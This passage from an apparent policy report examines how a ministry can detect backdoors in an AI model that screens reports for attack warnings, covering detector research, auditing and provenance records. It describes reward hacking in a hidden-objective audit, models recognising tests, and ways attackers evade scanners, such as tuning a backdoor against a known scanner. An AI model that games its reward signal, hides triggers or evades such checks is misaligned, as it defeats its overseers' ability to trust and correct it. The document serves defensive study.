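Recognising a test is not evidence of compromise. Tests often look artificial, and a capable model that remarks on this may behave just as well in real use. But the trend makes good test results harder to interpret. Counting the models' remarks doesn't show how often they recognise tests, since a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

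The warning staff has an advantage here because its work is repetitive. It can slip old reports with known outcomes into the daily stream, using the same template, tools and date format as the current ones, so that the model has few clues to tell them apart. The staff should change names and dates that would reveal a report's age, and avoid reports that the contractor used for fine-tuning, since the model may have memorised the right answers.

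### What a clean result is worth

A clean result from these checks is weak evidence that nobody has compromised the model, but much better evidence of how the model performs on an ordinary day. A model that handles 10,000 varied reports correctly is unlikely to have been crudely sabotaged or to have a bias that affects most of its work. Any backdoor it has must depend on something rare in those reports, which the attacker must be able to supply at the right time. The checks are still worth keeping because these limits make an attack harder.

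A bad result deserves more weight than a good one. If the model prints what looks like poisoned training data, or skips reports that name a certain exercise, the staff should restrict its use at once, whatever the cause.

The most useful extra check doesn't rely on the model at all. Suppose a backdoor has hidden five reports of attack preparations among the 4,950 that the model didn't flag. An analyst who reads 100 of these at random has about a one in ten chance of finding at least one of the five. But if the neighbour can put the trigger only in its own messages, and these make up 500 of the unflagged reports, reading a random 100 of those instead raises the chance to about two in three.

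## What inspection of a model can find

Tests on ordinary reports can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger never appears in those reports. But planting a backdoor changes a model's weights, and an inspector who has the model file can look for signs of that change. IARPA funded research on this problem through TrojAI, a programme it announced in 2019 and extended in 2022. IARPA's web page *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing but treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian. The programme concentrated on finished models because an agency that gets its models from suppliers often can't see the training data.

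The research teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in the weights, without running the model. Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards to an input that sets off a backdoor.

### Blind tests on hidden models

For each round of tests, NIST and its partners trained a set of models, some clean and some with backdoors, and split the set into three parts. Research teams received the first part to develop their detectors. NIST kept the second for scoring and the third to check whether good scores held up on fresh models. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software, and NIST ran them on machines with no internet connection, so no researcher could study a hidden model by hand and present the answer as the detector's. In later rounds, NIST released fewer models for development, sometimes only one clean model and one with a backdoor,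 to make the test more realistic.

A detector gives each model a score, and its user decides how high a score counts as a flag. A lower threshold raises the detection rate, which is the share of compromised models that the detector flags. It also raises the false-alarm rate, the share of clean models that the detector flags by mistake. TrojAI's main measure, ROC-AUC, takes in every possible threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, and it equals the chance that a random compromised model outscores a random clean one:

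AUC = P(score of compromised model > score of clean model)

Ties count as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that ranks every compromised model above every clean one gets 1.0.

The programme first used a measure that heavily penalised confident wrong answers. Reese and colleagues write that teams spent a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities to suit it, so the programme switched to ROC-AUC. ROC-AUC is a better test of whether a detector can tell compromised models from clean ones, but it depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gave every clean model 97% and every compromised model 98% would get a perfect 1.0. An official therefore shouldn't read a detector's score as the probability of a compromise, and should ask for its detection rate and false-alarm rate at a stated threshold.

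### Weight analysis

To use weight analysis, an inspector collects many models of the same design, some clean and some with backdoors. The inspector reduces each layer of each model to a few summary numbers, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread, and trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart. The inspector then runs the classifier on the same numbers from the suspect model.

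One simple version needs only the last layer of an image classifier. That layer has a row of weights for each category, and the category with the highest total wins. If a backdoor sends any picture with a yellow square to "speed limit", that category has to accept a much wider range of features than the others, so positive weights pile up in its row. The inspector adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the whole range. For row totals of 10, 11, 12, 12, 13 and 25,

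Q = (25 − 13)/(25 − 10) = 0.8

Chance rarely produces so large a gap among six values, so the last category deserves a closer look.

Comparing whole networks is harder because a network's neurons can be rearranged without changing what it does. Two models may behave identically yet have different weights in every position. One team therefore sorted each layer's weights by size before comparing them. On a set of models that read handwritten digits, this raised the AUC from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.87. But sorting discards information about position, and it made results worse for some models that had all started from the same base model. For those, subtracting the base model's weights and examining the difference usually helped.

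Weight analysis can be very fast. In one round on malware detectors, a team's program checked all the models in about ten minutes, with an AUC of 0.99. The main drawback of weight analysis for the warning staff is that it needs a library of similar models already known to be clean or backdoored. The ministry could make one by fine-tuning the supplier's base model many times, with and without backdoors of its own, but the classifier would then be trained only on backdoors that the ministry had thought of. It would also give the staff only a score, without a trigger they could test.

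### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion uses the same mathematics as training, but it adjusts the input and leaves the weights alone. For an image classifier, the inspector picks a possible target category and looks for a small patch that pushes other pictures into it. If x is a picture, t is the patch's pattern and m marks the area it covers, the altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m)x + mt

The search changes m and t step by step to reduce

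Σ error(f(x′), target) + λ|m|

where f(x′) is the model's answer and λ sets the penalty for a large patch. The inspector repeats this for every category. If most categories need a patch that covers half the picture and one needs only a small square, the model probably has a backdoor that leads to that category. Searching every category in full is slow, so a method called K-Arm keeps switching to whichever target looks most promising. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods.

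Text is more difficult because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. A method called PICCOLO gets around this by replacing the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. It adjusts these probabilities to search for the trigger, and the inspector then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words with the highest probabilities. PICCOLO reached an AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models that sorted or labelled text.

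A language model that writes free text has no short list of output categories for an inspector to try. For these models, BAIT, a program from a Purdue University team, searches for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. Suppose poisoned training has taught a model to answer "routine exercise, no further action" whenever it sees the trigger. Each word of that answer then strongly predicts the next, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT adds each word in the vocabulary in turn to a set of ordinary prompts and follows the most likely continuation. If each next word stays very likely whatever the prompt, BAIT flags the resulting sentence as probably planted.

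### Which method coped with larger models

Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. In a February 2023 round on models that locate objects in pictures, the best inversion method got an AUC of 0.93, while two weight-analysis methods got 0.75 and at most 0.56. Older inversion programs would have needed an average of 50 hours per model, far more than the ten minutes an earlier round allowed. The Purdue team met that limit by dropping unpromising targets early.

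Weight analysis did about as well as inversion on small models, including ones that play simple games. It works less well on larger models, especially the largest language models, because they have many more weights than their tasks need and an attacker can spread a backdoor thinly among them.

Inversion's weakness is that it assumes a small, consistent trigger. Researchers in the programme also designed an attack, GRASP, that defeats such searches by altering how quickly the model's output changes near the trigger. An attacker who knows which scanner a government uses could do something similar.

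### A perfect score and twelve harder models

In an April 2024 round of tests on language models, the top four detectors each scored a perfect 1.0. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and say that these models make traditional detection methods obsolete. That claim is easier to reconcile with the scores given what the detectors had to find. The models were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, their triggers and planted outputs were fixed strings of words, and NIST included a backdoored model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time.

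NIST had also trained models that failed this requirement. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute ran the same four detectors on 12 of these models, in which no trigger was reliable enough to meet it. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did no better than chance. Twelve models are too few for a precise measurement, and a similar experiment on question-answering models found that AUC typically fell by less than 0.05. Unreliable backdoors therefore aren't always harder to find, but a detector that scores perfectly on reliable ones may do worse on them.

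An attacker might accept an unreliable backdoor for some jobs but not others. Suppose a backdoor works 60% of the time, independently on each occasion. The chance that it hides all five reports of attack preparations from the warning staff is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, which is too low to rely on when planning an invasion. But if the attacker wants a coding model to insert at least one flaw in five attempts, the chance of success is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. A ministry should therefore trust a clean scan less for a model that writes software than for one that reads reports.

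### Overfitting and false alarms

A detector overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its practice models rather than the general signs of a backdoor. In one image round, three successive entries from the same team did very well on the practice models and poorly on the hidden ones. Detectors also did worse on models from other rounds, although some teams' later entries transferred better. NIST's analysts estimated that the settings of a single round allowed about 900 million different models, of which they could examine roughly 300. The detectors were fairly robust to changes in a network's design but very sensitive to how long and how fast the model had trained and to the kind of trigger, all of which a real attacker chooses.

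False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models develop natural vulnerabilities that scanners mistake for backdoors. Ex-Ray tries to separate the two. Suppose a face-recognition model normally tells Alex from Brian by the nose, and a scanner finds a patch that makes the model mistake Alex for Brian. Ex-Ray compares the neurons that the patch affects with those that normally distinguish the two men. If they largely match, the patch is imitating Brian's nose and the vulnerability is natural. If the patch works through different neurons, somebody probably planted a backdoor. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one earlier scanner by 17% to 41%.

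Combining detectors can also reduce errors. Reese and colleagues found that combinations drawn from several teams did better than combinations of one team's programs, presumably because different methods make different mistakes. However, the benefits of combining detectors were less consistent on the final set of hidden models. A government that can afford two detectors should buy them from groups that use different methods and test the pair on models that neither group has seen.

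### Removing a backdoor

From 2022, TrojAI also funded work on repairing models, because throwing away a large model is expensive. A repair has to disable the backdoor without spoiling the model, so the programme scored it on both:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × Q₁/Q₀

A is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works, and Q is the model's score on ordinary tasks. Both are measured before (0) and after (1) the repair. A repair that halves A and lowers Q by a tenth scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

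The best methods for street-sign classifiers scored above 0.9, but on a December 2024 leaderboard for language models, the top entry averaged 0.52. The backdoors still worked about 66% of the time after that entry's repairs. Another entry reduced this to about 41%, but its repaired models scored only 25% on a standard multiple-choice test with four options per question, which is what guessing would give.

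Even a high score doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone, and Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. If the warning staff finds a backdoor, replacing the model with one from a trustworthy source is safer than repairing it.

The programme's results also don't cover the most capable models. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI didn't evaluate models with more than about 7 billion weights, advanced reasoning models or AI agents. Many of the systems that governments are now adopting fall into at least one of these groups.

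### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner for language models that doesn't need a library of example models or any knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to print their own poisoned training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe four steps:

1. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, and collects 510 outputs under different settings.
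2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in the outputs, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these strings into short candidates, tries each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and ranks them by how far the model reacts as it would to a trigger.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them causes a large change in the model's answers.

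The ranking in the third step combines three signals. One comes from attention, the calculation that sets how strongly each word affects the processing of the others. The words of a trigger interact strongly with one another, while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. The other two are that the model's output becomes more predictable and that its usual answer becomes less likely. For a candidate x, the scanner averages

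L(x) = γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D

over the prompts. A is the attention that the prompt pays to the candidate, H is the randomness of the output, and D is the log-probability of the model's usual answer, scaled for the size of the vocabulary. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each signal. All three quantities should be low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest totals.

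The researchers tested it on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed hostile sentence when triggered, and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In most of the misses, the trigger was lost in the second step or was not among the final ten.

This is a good result, but the test was narrow for one covering 47 models. The researchers had made 45 of the models from five base models, and all 41 in the larger group had the same trigger. Half the fine-tuning examples for that group were poisoned, so the models had many chances to memorise the trigger. A model trained on 250 poisoned pages among billions of clean ones might not reproduce any of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, or use one that depends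 on context.

The 13 clean models are too few to establish that the false-alarm rate is low. The upper limit on that rate is 23% by the 3/n rule and about 21% by exact calculation, so the scanner could still wrongly flag one clean model in five. Testing a few hundred clean models would settle the question at modest cost, and a government that plans to rely on the scanner should run that test itself.

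The same study also tested BAIT, which had a perfect record in TrojAI. BAIT caught 92% of the study's poisoned models in one family, 77% in another and 43% in a third. Because Bullwinkel and colleagues were comparing BAIT with their own scanner, which did better on all three families, an independent comparison would be useful. Even so, the figures are consistent with TrojAI's finding that detectors lose accuracy on unfamiliar models.

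Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can reach a model only through a supplier's online service can't use it. It also works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. The warning staff would have to adapt the scanner's last step, because a backdoor that stops the model from flagging a report produces no hostile sentence or faulty code to detect. Their engineers could instead add each candidate trigger to a few hundred old reports of real attack preparations and count how many the model still flags.

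That change would make a positive result very valuable. If adding one odd phrase makes the model ignore most of those reports, the staff has proof of a dangerous flaw that anyone can reproduce, even if the scanner has a high false-alarm rate.

### Anthropic's auditing exercise

Scanners look for one kind of fault, whereas human investigators can follow up anything that seems strange. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well investigators do. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of getting high scores from the software that rates answers during training, even by exploiting that software's flaws. For example, the model would put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong because it had learned that the software gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

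Four teams that didn't know the objective then had three days to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found it. They searched the training data, questioned the model in unusual ways and used tools that break a network's internal activity down into recognisable concepts. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, as an ordinary customer would, did not find the objective.

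Only one team was in that position, so bad luck or less skill could explain its failure. The exercise was also easier than searching for a backdoor, because the hidden objective affected ordinary answers and needed no secret trigger. But the result makes sense, since training data can directly describe what the model has learned. A ministry that wants to be able to investigate a model should secure access to the weights and training data in its contract, before it has reason to be suspicious.

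### AI agents as inspectors

By late 2026, AI systems were doing some of this inspection. An agent built the detector for Zeng and colleagues' seven-neuron edit, and GPT-6 Astra could usually tell Goworek and colleagues' poisoned model from a clean one. An agent can try many lines of enquiry at once, and it could repeat something like the auditing exercise on every update more cheaply than any human team could.

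Neither result applies directly to the warning model, because the detector dealt with one known kind of edit and Astra had a clean model for comparison. The ministry should choose an agent from a different supplier than the model it inspects. The best use of such an agent is to find leads that people can check, such as a candidate trigger or a suspicious group of training examples.

### What a scan result is worth

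To know what a scan result means, the staff needs three numbers: the detection rate d, the false-alarm rate f and the prior π, which is the probability of a compromise before the scan. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a compromise after a clean result is

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

and after a flag it is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

Suppose that 1% of models like the staff's are compromised, and that a scanner flags 80% of compromised models and 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, 1,000 are compromised, and the scanner flags 800 of them and misses 200. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 clean models and passes the other 94,050. A model that passes therefore has a 200 in 94,250 chance of being compromised, or about 0.2%. A flagged model has an 800 in 5,750 chance, or about 14%. About six in seven flags are false alarms, even though the scanner correctly passes 95% of clean models.

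This calculation assumes that the scanner catches 80% of all the compromises an attacker might use, but laboratories measure detection rates on backdoors they know how to make. If the scanner can't detect half of possible compromises, and flags those at the same 5% rate as clean models, its overall detection rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5% = 42.5%. The probability of a compromise is then about 0.6% after a clean result, three times the earlier estimate, and about 8% after a flag.

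| Prior | After a clean result | After a flag | After a clean result, if half are invisible | After a flag, if half are invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 1.6% | 0.06% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 14% | 0.6% | 8% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 64% | 6.3% | 49% |

In every row, a clean result divides the odds of a compromise by the same factor, (1 − f)/(1 − d), which is 4.75 for the scanner as advertised and about 1.7 if half of compromises are invisible to it. If an attacker has tested the backdoor against the same scanner and made sure that it passes, the factor is 1 or less, and a clean result provides no reassurance. Governments therefore have good reason not to disclose which scanners they use.

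A flag should lead to more checks, not to an announcement that the model is compromised. If a second scanner with the same error rates also flags the model, the probability rises from 14% to about 72%, provided the two scanners' errors are independent. If the same natural shortcut causes false alarms in both scanners, the second flag would add much less, and running the same scanner twice would add almost nothing.

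Laboratory results look more reassuring when many of the test models have backdoors. In one TrojAI image set, exactly half of the 288 models did. With a prior of 50%, the same scanner's flags would be right 94% of the time. A ministry that expects 94% of flags to be right and finds that only 14% are will soon start ignoring the scanner.

### Where a prior could come from

Nobody knows what share of the models in government use are compromised, so the 1% above is only an illustration. Counting known cases gives a very low figure, and the evidence for even the best-known case, DeepSeek's R1, is weak. But the figure is low partly because compromises are hard to find, and it averages over models that no foreign state cares about. A model used to warn of invasion is a much more attractive target than one used to edit emails.

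A government could try to measure the rate by scanning many models. If it flags a share q of them, the share that is compromised is about

π = (q − f)/(d − f)

Suppose it scans 1,000 models and flags 55, or 5.5%. With the scanner above, that suggests a rate of 0.5/75, or about 0.7%. But chance alone could move the number of flags by 14 either way, so the true rate could be between zero and about 2.5%. And if the scanner's false-alarm rate is really 5.5% and not 5%, the estimate drops to zero. A survey like this can rule out widespread crude backdoors, but it can't measure a low rate, and it misses any backdoor the scanner can't detect.

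Evidence about the particular model is more useful. Counter-intelligence officers may know whether the neighbour has tried to reach the supplier or the contractor, and how skilled its people are. Engineers can list who could have changed the training data and the weights, and judge whether anyone would have noticed. This evidence doesn't produce an exact number, but it can justify a range and give a reason for moving within it. If the contractor reports a break-in, for example, the staff might move from the 1% row of the table to the 10% row. The same clean scan would then leave a risk of 2% to 6%, instead of well under 1%.

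The staff should choose its range of priors before it sees the scan result, or it will be tempted to pick a prior that leads to the conclusion it wants. It should then calculate the risk at both ends of the range. If analysts would check the unflagged reports by hand whether the risk was 0.02% or 6%, they don't need a better prior. If the two ends lead to different decisions, the staff should find out more about who could have had access to the model, because another scan of the same kind won't narrow the range.

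## What records of origin can prove

Evidence about who could have changed a model comes mostly from its provenance, the record of where the model and its parts came from and who changed them. This record doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, so a backdoor that stays dormant during testing doesn't affect it. But the people and machines that make the records can get them wrong or falsify them, and each kind of record covers only part of the model's history.

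### Hashes and signatures

A matching hash proves that the ministry's file is identical to the one somebody hashed earlier, but not who made the file. An intruder who can replace both the file and its published hash can make them match.

Model signing makes that harder. The supplier hashes the weights, chat template and settings, then signs the result with a secret key. The ministry hashes the files it received and checks the signature with the supplier's public key. If anyone changed a single weight on the way, the check fails. To confirm that the public key belongs to the supplier, the ministry relies on a certificate, a statement signed by an organisation it already trusts. The keys at the top of this chain of trust are called roots.

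A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly these files, but not that the supplier meant to sign them. An intruder may have stolen the key or broken into the system that signs releases. An attacker could also deliver an old version with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid. The ministry should therefore also check the version and ask how many people can use the key.

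### Bills of materials and logs

A bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software in a system. Chu has released a machine-readable format for AI agents' bills of materials, with a program that checks whether a bill follows the format. Such a program can catch a missing field but not a false entry.

The list is most useful after something goes wrong. When two releases of Microsoft's agent package turned out to steal credentials, an organisation with an accurate list could have checked whether it used either of them, though the list would not have revealed the problem beforehand.

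Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and auditable records of what data developers used and where it came from. One way to protect a log is to include in each entry a hash of the previous entry. Changing an old entry then changes every later hash, so if the ministry keeps a copy of the latest hash, the contractor can't alter earlier entries without the ministry being able to tell. The contractor could still have made a false entry or left something out when first writing the log.

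### Hardware attestation

An attestation is a signed statement of which software, weights or process ran. Some chips can produce one themselves. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a secret key installed by the manufacturer. The ministry compares that hash with the hash of the software it approved. If the approved software hashes the weights before loading them, the attestation can cover the model too. A government could use such an attestation to check a machine in somebody else's data centre.

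*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes extending the idea to training. Each processor would attach a verifiable "receipt" to its results, and the receipts could include hashes of the training data. An auditor could then trace the finished weights back to their random starting point.

All this relies on the chip. According to *OVIG* (2026), AI workloads on trusted hardware can still be attacked through the chip's internal workings or the machine that hosts it. Even a perfect attestation only identifies what ran, so a server can correctly attest that it is running a particular model even if that model has a backdoor.

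### Re-running parts of a training run

A signature covers the finished file, but the ministry may also want to know whether the declared data produced it. In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a "proof of training data", a procedure for a developer to give a verifier evidence of which data produced a model. The developer keeps the data, the code and regular checkpoints, and the verifier re-runs some of the stretches between checkpoints. The developer also commits in advance to the random seed used in training, so it can't pick a convenient one later. The researchers also used the fact that models briefly memorize recent training examples unusually well, so a checkpoint is suspect if it shows no such memorization of the data it supposedly just processed.

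This is the closest equivalent to Wheeler's compiler check, with the data and training code taking the place of source code. *SciCheck* (2026) describes one version in detail. The developer first commits to its whole record by publishing a hash built from it. Only afterwards does anyone reveal the random numbers that decide which segments to check, so the developer can't tidy up just those. For each chosen segment, the verifier starts from the recorded weights w, repeats the recorded training steps and arrives at weights ŵ. It compares these with the developer's recorded result, w′:

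e = |ŵ − w′| / |ŵ − w|

The error e is the discrepancy as a share of the distance the weights moved. The developer fails if e reaches a tolerance δ in any segment. The verifier sets δ by re-running segments of its own honest training and multiplying the largest error by a safety margin.

The tolerance is necessary because computers round numbers. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that the resulting small differences can accumulate until two runs produce different weights.

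But a tolerance gives a dishonest developer room to cheat. Suppose δ is 1%, and each of 10,000 segments moves the weights by one unit. The developer could add a push of just under 0.01 units in the same direction in each segment, for a total of almost 100 units. If the honest movements pointed in unrelated directions, they would add up to only √10,000, or 100 units. Pushes too small to fail any check could therefore move the weights about as far as the training itself. This is a worst case, since later training would probably undo some of the pushes.

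*OPEN-1B* (2026) needs no tolerance. Its operations give bit-for-bit identical results on different manufacturers' hardware, and its data order is fixed in advance. An auditor with a single device can replay a step that a whole cluster performed, and any difference counts as a failure. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues proposed another method, which rounds intermediate results so that errors don't build up. *TAO* (2025) warns that exact replay is significantly slower and takes significant engineering work. OPEN-1B is also far smaller than a leading model.

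Checking only a sample saves money but can miss a brief change. If re-running 1% of the segments costs 1% of the original computing bill, checking a $200 million run would cost about $2 million. The chance of catching a developer who cheated in s segments would be about

1 − 0.99ˢ

Re-running a random 1% of training segments has a 95% chance of catching tampering if 300 segments were altered, but only a 1% chance if one was. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents could fit into a single segment of a large run, though a backdoor learned from one segment might fade as training continues. Cryptographic proofs could in principle cover every step without re-running any, but *OVIG* describes them as still computationally demanding and hard to use for large models.

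The ministry can check the contractor's work more easily, because fine-tuning on a few thousand old reports is a small job that it can repeat in full. If the training software produces exactly the same weights from the same data each time, the ministry would catch a contractor who secretly added even one report that changed them.

### Checking a model behind an online service

When a supplier keeps the weights on its own servers, the ministry can't hash them. It could send the service some test prompts and compare the answers with those from an approved copy. This might reveal that the supplier has switched to a cheaper model, but not that the model has a dormant backdoor.

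A better check is to recompute a random sample of real requests. An auditor who holds the approved weights can do this even if the supplier's chips round differently from the auditor's. TAO sets an error limit for each type of operation in the network. If the results differ by more than the limit, a dispute procedure narrows the disagreement to a single operation, which takes little computation to check. Exact replication is harder, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists six possible obstacles to it, including hardware errors.

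This kind of audit can prove that the service used the approved weights for the sampled requests, but not for the others, so the supplier must not know in advance which requests the auditor will choose. A ministry that can run the model on its own network avoids this problem.

### A signed model trained on poisoned data

Suppose that before each spring exercise, the neighbour sends messages that teach the warning model to treat a certain phrase as routine. The contractor fine-tunes the model on reports that quote these messages, logs every report and signs the finished model. The ministry finds that the signature is valid, the bill of materials is complete and the log is accurate, and it gets the same weights when it repeats the fine-tuning. The model has a backdoor even though all these records are true.

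The records do better against other attacks:

| Check | Would it reveal a file swapped during delivery? | Would it reveal data the contractor secretly added? | Would it reveal the neighbour's planted messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Yes, unless the attacker can use the signing key | No | No |
| Bill of materials | No, unless it includes the file's hash | Only if the contractor lists the data | No |
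| Data log | No | Only if someone else controls what enters it | No, though it shows which reports to examine |
| Attestation when the model runs | Yes, if it covers the weights | No | No |
| Full repeat of the fine-tuning | Yes, if the ministry compares the result with the delivered file | Yes, if replay is exact | No, because it repeats the poisoning |

The staff can use this to update its estimate of the risk from each route separately. Suppose it starts with a 1% risk for each route, or 3% in all. A valid signature from a well-protected key removes nearly all the risk of a swapped file, which leaves a total of about 2%. An exact repeat of the fine-tuning removes the risk of secret additions and leaves about 1%. More signatures won't reduce that last 1%. To do that, the staff would have to examine the contents of the reports, or retrain without the neighbour's messages and see which answers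 change.

Records become more useful once somebody finds the planted messages. The log shows which versions of the model were trained on them, so the ministry can discard those versions and retrain from a clean starting point. Without a log, it might have to discard every version.

### A model built entirely inside government

A ministry that distrusts its suppliers might train a model from scratch in its own building. No company could then hide behaviour in the base model or send a poisoned update, and no outside contractor would handle the data. Outsiders would also find it harder to steal or swap the weights.

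The ministry's own engineers could still tamper with the model, and the model would still need outside text. At 20 training tokens per weight, a model with 13 billion weights needs 260 billion tokens. If the staff's 5,000 daily reports averaged 500 tokens each, collecting that many tokens would take about 285 years. The ministry would have to use public web pages, and the neighbour can publish those too.

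The chips would also come from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses accomplices in the supply chain who could plant hardware backdoors. Planting one takes rare skills, but a state would need to recruit only a few people who have them, and one academic interviewed for the paper estimated that Europe alone has at least 200 serious hardware security researchers.

The ministry would probably also get a weaker model, since it is unlikely to match the hundreds of millions of dollars that companies spend on a leading one. Whether the extra security is worth it depends on the job. Suppose a commercial model misses 5% of reports of attack preparations and has a 2% chance of containing a backdoor that hides all of them. The ministry's model misses 20% but has only a 0.5% chance of such a backdoor. If a single report could reveal the attack, the commercial model is much better:

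- Commercial: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 ≈ 6.9% chance of missing it
- Government-built: 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.20 ≈ 20.4%

If there are five such reports and ordinary misses are independent, the commercial model has about a 2% chance of missing them all, and the government-built model about 0.5%. A backdoor can hide all five reports, which ordinary errors rarely do. These figures are invented, and a weak model may well miss similar reports together, which would reduce its advantage. Still, a ministry could sensibly keep the commercial model for daily work, fine-tune it in its own building and use a simpler government-built model as a second check.

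### Official guidance from 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, the NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency, published a guide to AI data security with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and allied agencies. The guide covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift, in which the data a system receives gradually stops resembling the data it was trained on. It recommends digital signatures, provenance tracking and secure storage.

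The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) followed in October with guidance on the whole AI supply chain, warning that ready-made models and outside datasets may already be compromised. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States joined a revised version in March 2026 (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence*).

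According to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026), the revision added advice to quarantine and test AI data before fully adopting it. This is useful because quarantine gives the ministry time to examine what the data contains, which a signature can't show. But NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* leaves each organisation to decide which measures to prioritise, so a ministry that tells its minister "we followed the guidance" should list the measures it took.

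### The December 2026 announcement

Signatures, certificates and attestations depend on public-key cryptography, and in December 2026 some of it came into doubt. On 2 December the NSA (2026) urged operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government, which Anthropic and OpenAI announced three days later. Anthropic says the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so rewriting the software that uses an affected method won't remove them.

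Neither the companies nor the government has said whether the discoveries let anyone forge a signature. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that they had not said whether the flaws break the affected standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

The NSA told operators to look for systems that use 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for signatures, but accepted a larger curve and the older RSA method as stopgaps. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concludes from this advice that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst replies in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026) that earlier NSA guidance already specified the same larger curve and RSA, so the NSA might have accepted the same stopgaps without any new attack.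 Hurst is right that the choice of stopgaps alone can't show whether there is a new attack.

Other public evidence doesn't settle whether anyone can forge signatures either. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and told readers to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. His advice may be a precaution rather than a description of the discovery. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the NSA wants to remove some methods widely used to sign software, but doesn't call them broken in its guidance. An official can justifiably tell a minister that forged signatures are a possibility to prepare for, and that no public evidence shows anyone can make them yet.

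If the neighbour could forge the supplier's signature, it could send the ministry an altered model that passed the signature check. Hashes offer some protection, because the methods on the NSA's list are all public-key methods and nothing published suggests that standard hash functions are affected. If the ministry records the hashes of its approved models now, a forger can't later pass off a different file as one of those models. The ministry won't have a recorded hash for a new update, so it should get one from the supplier by a separate route, such as a courier.

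The longer-term remedy is to change the signatures. The main post-quantum replacement is ML-DSA, and NIST (2026) remains confident in it after assessing Anthropic's published work on lattices. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. A cautious supplier could sign each model with both ML-DSA and an older method, and the ministry could require both signatures to be valid, so that a forger would have to defeat two different kinds of mathematics.

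The ministry has to remove the old roots as well as add new keys because, as Hurst explains, a computer that still trusts an old root will accept certificates forged under it. Removing them may be impossible for keys built into hardware, and the NSA warns that some equipment may need replacing. Attestation could therefore take longer to repair than model signing, and the ministry should ask chip suppliers whether they can change the signing method after purchase.

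From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant cryptography. Otto reports a 2030 deadline for the rest of the federal government to complete the transition, while Matishak and Martin report 2035, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems, including 2031 for their digital signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027. Until its suppliers have finished the transition, the ministry should ask which signature method was used for each update and should not install an update on the basis of an older type of signature alone.

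## How much an output proves when compromise cannot be ruled out

Scans, tests and records can reduce the chance that someone has compromised the warning model, but some doubt will remain when the model raises an alarm. The staff can then calculate how far the alarm should raise its estimate of the danger, instead of simply believing or ignoring it. Once the chance of tampering reaches a few per cent, it affects the result more than the model's accuracy does.

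### What an alarm is worth

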